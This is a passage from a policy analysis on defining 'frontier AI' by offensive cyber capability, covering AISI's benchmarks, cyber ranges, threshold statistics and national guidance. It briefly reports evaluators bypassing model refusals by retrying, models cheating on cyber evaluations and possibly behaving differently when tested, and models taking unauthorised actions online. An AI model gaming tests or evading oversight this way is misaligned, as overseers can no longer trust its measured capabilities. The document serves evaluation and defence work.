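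Her procedural proposals may be easier to adopt because they don't require the government to reveal any threshold. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority.

In theory, a developer in a voluntary scheme can already release its model when the 30 days end. Putting that right in writing would make it harder for officials to extend a review through informal pressure. But a formal list of outcomes that includes "proceed with conditions" and "limited deployment" would look much more like the licensing system that the order rules out. The government would need powers from Congress or an existing statute to make those outcomes binding.

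### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified but bring in outside assessors. It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Its examples, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience with AI and cyber security. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when authorising cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

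These centres don't take money from the companies whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. But they depend on government funding, and those the Federation gives as examples already have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their staff could well tell the NSA that a test was faulty, but might find it harder to tell an important customer that it had set the threshold at the wrong level.

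Outside assessment also takes time. If a centre needed 10 days and the NSA waited for its report, the agency would have 20 of its 30 days left. The two could test the model at the same time, but then more people would have access to it before release. The Federation considers the extra burden manageable because the centres already have the necessary contracts and facilities.

The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they perform. The operator of a city's water supply, for instance, could qualify. Publishing them would make political favouritism easier to recognise without revealing anything about the cyber tests.

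The government could adopt both De Mooy's public line and outside assessors, because they address different problems. The public line is meant to help a developer predict whether its model will need a review, and outside assessors would not help with that. But a public line would not correct a faulty classified test. With both in place, Lantern's developer would know to ask for a review, and if it appealed against the result, the appeal authority would have a second assessment to compare with the NSA's.

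## How cyber capability is measured against a threshold

The NSA keeps its cyber benchmark secret, but a government could build a threshold from methods that evaluators have published. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short hacking challenges, has them attack simulated company networks, and estimates the length of the longest tasks they can complete reliably. Each method produces a score, so officials could choose a cutoff and designate every model above it. How they run the test also affects which models score above the cutoff.

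### Isolated challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model receives a deliberately vulnerable program or website and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. It can normally reach the flag only by exploiting the vulnerability. The answer is either right or wrong, so a computer can score it. Cybench, a public collection from 2024, contains 40 challenges from hacking competitions.

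In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compares models on its own set of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. Each model attempts every task five times, and its score is the average success rate.

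Even within one domain, an average score can hide the capability that worries officials most. A model that solves everything except the eight expert tasks scores 62 out of 70, or 89 per cent. A model that solves all the expert tasks but fails 16 easier ones scores 54 out of 70, or 77 per cent. An 80 per cent threshold would cover only the model that can't do expert work. Officials could count only the expert tasks, but then each would be worth 12.5 percentage points, and one badly designed task could decide a model's status.

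Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on whether partial success counts. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, has several levels of success, up to full control of the target system. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading US models did so in 20. Kimi K3 would therefore meet a threshold of 30 per cent but not one that required full control in at least one task.

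Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. On a different set of challenges, scores for OpenAI's models rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

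Once the best models score close to 100 per cent, a test can no longer distinguish between them. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model by the consultancy noze, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or Astra may have learned about the older ones from its training data. Either way, officials would have to replace the tasks regularly, and the same score might mean something different each time.

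The main weakness of isolated challenges is that they test one skill at a time. A real attack can involve dozens of steps on many computers, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to connect them.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps form nine milestones and that the goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected database.

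The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens in each run. AISI publishes how many runs reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and did not finish any run. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. A threshold has to apply to a particular version of a model because versions with the same name can get different results.

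TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 finished one run in ten. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the most recent leading models in cyber skill.

Counting steps gives every step equal weight, although one difficult step can block all the later ones. Step counts also don't show why a model stopped, so AISI could not use them to tell whether open-weight models stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer checkpoint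 finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

In both ranges, the designers planted weaknesses for the model to find. Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research, took AISI five months to build with help from the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its network has no planted route to compromise, and the design went through a security review. The model must gain administrative control of the research systems without hints.

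AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, while an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

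A range without a planted route is closer to a real network, but evaluators have no fixed list of steps to count. If success means only reaching the final goal, a model that nearly reaches it scores the same as one that makes no progress. The published Zero Energy results clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, but they don't show how close Sol came to the final goal.

### Time horizons

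A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. AISI calculates it by estimating how long each of its isolated challenges would take a cyber expert, then comparing these times with the model's success rates. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes.

A common method assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is about

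1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The number k is larger if success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of one hour, because (1/4)^1 = 0.25 and 1/1.25 = 0.8. A threshold of two hours would cover this model at a 50 per cent success rate and exclude it at 80 per cent. With k at 0.5, its 80 per cent horizon would be only 15 minutes.

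Time horizons are useful for measuring progress because they have a familiar unit and aren't limited to a range from 0 to 100. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to four hours takes almost four doublings, or about 31 months at the slower rate and 18 at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the research non-profit METR's results on software tasks.

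Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not measure their horizons precisely, because they solved nearly all its longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. A government that set a threshold of 20 hours could not use this test to tell which models had reached it.

The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If the experts work slowly, or an estimate is too long, a model's horizon comes out too high. Some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, or the other way round, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything an expert does in two hours. The horizon also doesn't measure whether the model can link several tasks into one attack.

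### Three thresholds for the same range

The Last Ones can illustrate how much the choice of score matters. No government has published a definition of frontier AI based on this range, but suppose three did. The first would cover models that finish the range at least once in ten runs, the second would cover models that finish it in at least half their runs, and the third would cover models that complete an average of at least 16 steps, half the total.

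| Model | Runs finished | Average steps | Finishes once | Finishes half the runs | Averages half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | No | No | Yes, barely |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | At least 9.6 | Yes | No | Very probably |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | At least 19.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

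The "at least" figures count only the steps in completed runs. GPT-5.5 completed three of its ten runs, for a total of 96 steps, or 9.6 per run across all ten. To average 16, it would have to average a little over 9 steps in the other seven. It very probably did, since the weaker Opus 4.6 averages 16.

Only the newer Mythos checkpoint qualifies under all three rules. If a model only has to finish all the steps once, the earlier Mythos checkpoint, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 also qualify. If it only has to average half the steps, Opus 4.6 qualifies too. Opus 4.6 might not qualify if the law said "more than half", or if its published average of 16 steps was rounded up from 15.6.

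The best rule depends on the danger. If a single successful attack could do great harm and the attacker loses little by failing, it is reasonable to require the model to finish only once. A model that finishes 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But if defenders would notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out, reliability matters more, and a government might prefer to require the model to finish half its runs. An average of half the steps works better as an early warning, because a model that regularly gets halfway may need only a modest improvement to finish.

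### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. If it succeeds in 3, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The bottom of the interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the top is the rate at which three or fewer would. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent.

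The two intervals overlap heavily. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap of three or more finishes would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore not enough to show that the newer checkpoint is better, though it probably is, since it also finished Cooling Tower.

A rule that requires success in at least half of ten runs would often misclassify models whose true success rate is near 50 per cent. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent would pass more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would fail about one time in six. A rule that requires only one success depends even more directly on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but a 96 per cent chance in thirty. If the number of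 runs isn't fixed, an evaluator could get almost any weak model to pass by running it enough times.

More runs would help. AISI puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so a hundred would cost only about $8,500. But even 60 successes in 100 runs would give an interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent, which barely separates the model's success rate from the threshold.

A legal rule also has to specify how to treat doubtful cases. If it covered every model whose true success rate might be 50 per cent or more, both versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would qualify, because their intervals include 50 per cent. Kimi K3 would not, because the top of its interval is about 45 per cent. If the government instead had to show that a model's true rate was above 50 per cent, none of the five would qualify.

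GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so the confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 74 per cent. This is strong evidence about its performance on this range under these conditions. But the interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, not for differences between the range and a real network.

### Token budgets

Evaluators have to decide how many tokens a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million per task when it estimates time horizons and up to 100 million per run on a cyber range. At the average token price of an Opus 4.6 range run, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and few attackers would give up after spending so little.

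AISI chose the low limit to keep results comparable over time and to stop the best models from solving every task, but it acknowledges that the results understate what those models can do. GPT-5.5 failed to solve one of AISI's longest tasks under the limit, but solved it on every attempt without the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

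The Decoder reports that giving models more computing time raised their success rates by up to 25 per cent in AISI's tests on seven benchmarks, with particularly large gains in cyber security and software development. Newer models gained more than older ones. A low cap on computing time therefore lowers newer models' scores most and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* accordingly says that raising the cap also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

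A threshold could specify a budget in dollars instead of tokens, which would be closer to the limit an attacker faces. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. $85 would therefore pay for one run with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs wouldn't necessarily make V4-Pro dangerous, because they are little use if it always gets stuck at the same step. What a dollar threshold covers would also change with prices, as it does under the AI Kill Switch Act.

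In a note for METR (2026), a researcher suggests that evaluators can report the score alone if extra spending hardly changes it, but must account for spending in the metric if it brings large gains. A cyber threshold could then require a certain success rate within a stated budget, such as success in half the runs at no more than $500 each.

### Safeguards and defenders

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards of the OpenAI models it tested on Zero Energy, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get the public versions to do. Disabling safeguards is also the only reliable way to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose users can often remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the evaluators got around the refusals by trying again a few times.

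If the threshold decides who may use a product, officials also need test results with the safeguards on. A model that completes 6 of 10 runs without safeguards and 0 of 10 with them is dangerous if someone steals it, but may be fairly safe as a monitored service. The ten failures are only weak evidence that the service is safe, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 per cent.

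The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The Last Ones has no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy adds automated protection on individual computers, but nobody watches the network or responds to an attack. AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections that didn't work well with the simulation. A configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

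Active defence could greatly reduce attackers' success. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender that changed the network's rules during the attack cut attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55 per cent. The company sells security technology, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, a model that meets a threshold on an undefended range might still fail against a well-defended company.

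Other conditions make the results too low. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI expects better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them, and that it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for performance on Zero Energy itself, apart from the unintended head start, but it is a less safe assumption for networks with a security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

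A high score can also come from cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by exploiting a fault in the test, it gets full marks without showing the skill the task was meant to measure, so evaluators have to check how it succeeded. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

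### Whether the model or the system crosses the line

A model needs a harness to run its commands when it attacks a range. On The Last Ones, AISI used a fairly simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using standard security tools. Every score from a range therefore measures the model and harness together, even if the law uses it to classify the model alone.

With a better harness, Lantern, the hypothetical specialist in software flaws, might finish six runs in ten instead of one, which would take it over a threshold of half the runs. AISI took part in a 2025 exercise on how to test AI agents. The report on that exercise repeats a warning from earlier rounds that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

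One solution is to classify the model by its best result with any harness an attacker could plausibly obtain. This suits decisions about publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't control what other people build around them. But Lantern could then become a frontier model as soon as someone published a better harness. Its developer would have to follow other people's work to know its own legal position, and the regulator would have to keep testing old models with new harnesses.

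Classifying the system instead of the model works well when a company sells a hacking tool to security teams, because the company controls the harness, the safeguards and who can buy the tool. But it works badly for an open-weight model such as Lantern. If neither the model nor the harness qualifies separately, nobody has a duty until someone combines them, and a person who does that to commit a crime is unlikely to notify the authorities.

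The boundary between a model and its harness may also be getting harder to draw. During the Zero Energy tests, the Astra models built or repaired some of their own tools. A capable model can thus make up for part of what a simple harness lacks, so results with a simple harness may become a better guide to the model itself. Until then, a threshold for models needs at least a named harness or a rule for choosing one. For open-weight releases, it makes sense to use the strongest publicly available harness. For a hosted product, officials could test both the model with a strong harness and the complete system that customers will use.

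### Thresholds based on judgement

AI companies have set their own cyber thresholds, and some rely on expert judgement instead of a fixed score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a "High" and a "Critical" level. Infosecurity Magazine describes models at the High level as able to help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits.

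OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

These descriptions capture the danger more directly than a benchmark score does, but their wording leaves a lot to judgement. One expert might count five systems as "many" while another might not, and the framework doesn't specify which defences make a target "hardened". OpenAI judged Astra using both automated benchmarks and expert assessments. This combination is harder to game than a single test, and it lets experts discount results caused by a faulty setup, but another group could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

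The evidence on Astra leaves room for disagreement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reports that Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and developed a working exploit. That is relevant to the first way of reaching Critical, but one database isn't "many" critical systems. The Zero Energy result is relevant to the second, because the Astra models received only a goal and found their own route through a network with strong security controls. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report on the results from cursdeguvernare.ro, says this behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are at the Critical level. A sceptic could reply that a network with no one defending it isn't hardened.

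In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, though it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Treating a model as Critical until it is shown to be below the threshold is sensible when tests tend to understate capability. In AISI's later tests, both Astra models solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it, which is consistent with those ratings.

A developer that rates its own model has a reason to rate it low, because a higher rating can delay a release or limit sales. Outside tests can reduce this problem if they measure everything the threshold covers. Lantern could reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many important systems, even if it can't plan a long attack. In that case, it would probably do poorly on The Last Ones, and a regulator that relied only on that range would not learn that the model had reached Critical.

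## How cyber agencies and financial regulators define frontier AI in guidance

Cyber agencies and financial regulators can use the term "frontier AI" much more loosely than the NSA or OpenAI, because they mostly advise organisations on how to defend themselves rather than decide which models to restrict. Many published warnings in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Most explain the term in a sentence or two, and some don't explain it at all.

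### Several wordings in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises public bodies and businesses, has described frontier AI in several different ways. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, which it published on 23 April 2026, describes frontier AI as "the most advanced models of AI software". It adds that these models "have demonstrated the ability to discover vulnerabilities in software products", but doesn't make that ability a condition. A new model that leads on every general test would therefore still count as frontier AI if nobody had tried it on software flaws.

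Six weeks later, NCSC New Zealand left out the sentence about cyber in *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), its guidance for government bodies. There the agency refers to "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available" and expects them to be better than earlier generations at automation, reasoning and decision-making. It adapted this text from the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, which uses the same phrase. Two weeks after the guidance for government bodies, the agency returned to its April wording in guidance for network defenders. Its quarterly report *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* applies the term to "the latest models", which "excel in advanced reasoning and autonomous task execution".

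Few readers will have noticed the differences, but they would matter in a legal test. For example, a small, cheap model for phones is one of the latest models on the day of its release, but it is far from the most advanced.

Australian definitions vary in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote a guide for company boards with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a professional body. Australian Signals Directorate and AICD (2026) describe frontier models as "typically characterised by advanced reasoning, software development capabilities, natural language processing or multimodal capabilities". (Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text.) They add that developers train these models at scale with state-of-the-art techniques. The word "typically" means that a model can lack any of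 these capabilities and still qualify.

The institute announced the guide a day later with a differently worded definition. AICD (2026) defines frontier AI as the most advanced generation of models, with "sophisticated reasoning, coding and autonomous problem-solving capabilities". It adds that the models use "enormous computing resources", a detail that is not in the guide. AICD's *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had used a simpler description in May, "the most advanced AI systems currently available".

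The guide sets a much lower standard for frontier models than its announcement does. The guide describes them as able to do complex tasks that "conventional automated tools" cannot, while the announcement says their abilities "approach or exceed human performance in many complex tasks". A good chatbot from 2023 easily meets the guide's standard, and the guide says frontier models have been widely available since early that year. The same chatbot probably doesn't meet the announcement's standard.

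The reference to computing resources doesn't narrow the category much either. Lantern, the hypothetical specialist in software flaws, took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the chip speed and $2 hourly rent assumed earlier, that costs about $7 million, which is a huge expense for a small company but a trivial one for OpenAI.

### Cyber skill in Singapore and Canada

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, dated 15 April 2026, defines frontier models as "the most recent advanced AI models available" and describes their cyber skills as "at a level approaching or complementing cybersecurity practitioners".

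This is a rough level of capability, but it is too vague to use as a threshold because practitioners differ widely in skill. "Complementing" is an even lower standard, since an ordinary program that sorts security alerts complements the people who read them.

In Canada, the cyber agency's wording comes closest to making cyber performance the test for frontier AI. In *Frontier artificial intelligence*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security begins with "the most recent, capable and advanced models available", then says that these models "have been shown to exceed the performance expectations in the field of cyber security".

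The natural reading is that general capability defines the category and the cyber sentence describes the models in it. On that reading, Lantern is not frontier AI. If the cyber sentence defined the category instead, Lantern would probably qualify, because few people would expect a company of forty to build the world's best system for finding flaws.

However, exceeding expectations would be a poor test of whether a model is frontier. Suppose experts predict that a leading model will score 80 on a cyber benchmark and a weak one will score 10. If the leading model scores 78 and the weak one 20, only the weak model has exceeded expectations. The result would also depend on whose forecast counted. And once experts learned to expect rapid progress, fewer models would qualify, even though the models would be more dangerous.

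The word "available" is also slightly unclear. Most readers of the Cyber Centre's guide couldn't at first get access to Claude Mythos, its main example, so "available" must mean available to at least some people.

### The Five Eyes and British texts

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, published on 22 June 2026, the heads of their cyber security agencies warn that frontier models will change both attack and defence within months. They expect the models to "exceed current industry expectations", but the statement never defines frontier models.

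The head of the NSA's cyber security directorate and the acting director of CISA are among the signatories of the advice, which does not define frontier AI. Twenty days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had given both agencies a part in setting its classified cyber threshold, for which the NSA had to prepare an exact definition.

British authorities also tend to use the term without defining it. In a joint statement, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury say frontier models "represent a step-change in capability". They add that the models' cyber capabilities are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. If this description and Singapore's were both thresholds, a model slightly worse than a skilled practitioner would meet only Singapore's.

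In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to businesses in April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warn of a "new generation of AI models" that can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. They do not define frontier AI, and neither they nor the financial authorities repeat the government's 2023 definition.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses an equally wide audience. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a December post by Peter Haigh, opens by warning that the "unrelenting progress of frontier AI models" changes the risks for all organisations. The post does not define the term, and the NCSC also left it undefined in August when it wrote about frontier models that took unauthorised actions on the open internet.

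### Comparing the definitions

Guidance from cyber agencies and financial regulators can define frontier AI by general capability alone, by general capability with cyber skill as an example, or by cyber skill. The table classifies only the words that introduce the term, because nearly all these documents go on to discuss cyber attacks.

| Guidance | Words that introduce the term | Kind | Level of cyber skill |
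|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC New Zealand, 4 June; Australian Government | "most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available" | General only | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate and AICD, 5 August | Typically advanced reasoning, software development, language or multimodal skills | General only | None |
| AICD, 6 August | Most advanced generation; reasoning, coding, autonomous problem-solving | General only | None |
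| NCSC New Zealand, 23 April | "most advanced models of AI software" | General, cyber as illustration | Can find vulnerabilities |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 15 April | "most recent advanced AI models available" | General, cyber as illustration | Near or complementing practitioners |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | "most recent, capable and advanced models available" | General, cyber as illustration | Above expectations |
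| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | "step-change in capability" | No definition | Above a skilled practitioner |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 22 June | None | No definition | None |

None of these documents defines frontier AI by cyber skill, and none gives a numerical threshold. Those that describe a threshold in words don't name a test for whether a model has reached it.

### What the guidance asks of its readers

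The Five Eyes agencies ask leaders to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster and deal with software its makers no longer support. They also ask leaders to tighten control over who can log in and to rehearse for incidents. The agencies admit that "these actions are not new". Most of the other guidance contains the same recommendations, with different emphasis.

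The Australian agency gave the strongest advice on updates. On 9 April, two days after the Mythos announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to adopt a "patch every day" mentality. It suggested installing all updates, including those for minor flaws, because an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in. The Canadian Cyber Centre recommends checking for updates daily and testing them less before installing them. Singapore's agency wants organisations to fix every critical or high-severity flaw in internet-facing systems and to disconnect any development or test system they can't protect.

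New Zealand's April guidance gives senior leaders questions to put to their security teams, such as how the organisation would cope if it had to install updates more often. The June guidance for government bodies tells them to confirm which executives are accountable and to check their compliance with existing standards. The guidance for network defenders tells them to assume that attackers will get in. If an organisation uses AI to look for flaws in its own code, the guidance also advises running the tool in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible.

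In a statement on 24 June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) advised organisations to collect their activity logs in one place, separate important systems from the rest of the network and report incidents early. It also advised them to give staff clear rules on using AI tools, including how to handle sensitive information.

Several documents are aimed at boards. According to the Australian guide, directors should ask where minor weaknesses could combine into a major incident, and whether the company could keep running if it lost a critical system. Its immediate priorities are applying secure settings and fixing known flaws, followed by replacing old systems and restricting access. Using AI for defence is only a medium-term priority.

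Kendall and Jarvis ask British companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, get a government-backed security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for a free warning service. In Singapore, the head of the cyber agency wrote to the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure. He told them that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in a month, Computer Weekly reports.

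The British financial authorities expect firms to find and fix more flaws, and faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and recover quickly from disruption. Boards should understand the threat well enough to make decisions about it, and firms should consider whether they have appropriate insurance. But the authorities say the note is "not intended to introduce new expectations".

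Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), similarly ties its advice to existing guidelines. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in April, suggests that institutions keep an up-to-date technology inventory, test their defences against AI-enabled attacks and monitor how well suppliers cope with frequent updates. The underlying cyber-risk rules apply whichever tools an attacker uses, so a British or Canadian bank can't avoid these measures by arguing that the attacker's model was not frontier AI.

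### Why the advice works without a threshold

Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a security update. The update reveals the flaw it repairs, so attackers can start working on an exploit as soon as the update is released. The company is exposed for 4 days if a weak model helps them finish in 10 days, but for 13 days if a strong model helps them finish in 1 day.

If the company cuts its delay to 2 days, it is no longer exposed to attackers with the weak model, and its exposure to attackers with the strong model falls to 1 day. It is safer in both cases, so it can follow the advice without knowing which model an attacker has.

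An organisation would rarely find out whether an attacker had used a frontier model, because attackers don't disclose which model helped to write an exploit and evidence from the attack may not reveal it. A defence that the organisation activated only against frontier models would therefore be useless.

Differences between models may also matter less than the category "frontier AI" suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports in a 30 April update that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. It concludes that organisations can't treat such capabilities as "rare or unique". Elsewhere, the agency notes that a good harness can get strong results from widely available AI. One author, writing for RUSI, a defence think tank, also expects the capability to spread and doubts that anyone can contain it as if it belonged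 to a single model.

Much of the danger comes from old weaknesses. According to the same update, Mythos helped Mozilla fix 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, none of which was a new class of flaw. In November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. He blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", not new methods of attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. If he is right, existing defences should still prevent many attacks.

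Basic security measures won't prevent every attack. An organisation can't install an update for a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered, and Mythos caused alarm because it could find such flaws. Organisations can still limit the damage by connecting fewer systems to the internet, dividing up the network and watching for unusual activity, none of which requires knowing the flaw in advance. But the Australian agency accepts that the new threat "will require more than getting the fundamentals right", including greater use of AI by defenders.

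### When readers need to know which models are meant

A threshold, or at least a clear example, becomes useful when a precaution has serious drawbacks. OSFI warns that frequent updates can make systems less stable. If one update in 500 caused an outage, a bank that installed 1,000 updates a year without testing them would have two outages a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many break-ins the bank avoids, and therefore on how capable the attackers' models are. In the earlier example, faster updating reduced the company's exposure by 4 days for the weak model and 12 days for the strong one.

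The Canadian Cyber Centre tells operators of critical infrastructure that they may have to prepare for long periods without connection to outside networks. For a power company, this could mean buying equipment, hiring staff and changing how it works with suppliers. Defining frontier AI as "the most recent, capable and advanced models" doesn't help the company's managers decide how much to spend.

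The Australian guide tells boards to ask which parts of the business would be most exposed if someone used frontier models against it, and OSFI suggests simulated attacks. A bank that wants to run such a test has to choose a model, and so has to decide which models count as frontier.

A bank's choice of model for testing its defences could decide the result. On AISI's simulated company network, the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, and the newer version of Mythos Preview finished six in ten. Suppose these are their true success rates and the bank's network is equally easy to attack. The probability of failing in all of five independent attempts would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, for Kimi K3 and 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent, for Mythos Preview. A bank that tested itself with Kimi K3 could easily conclude that it was safe from frontier AI, and it would find nothing in the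 guidance to show that it had used the wrong model.

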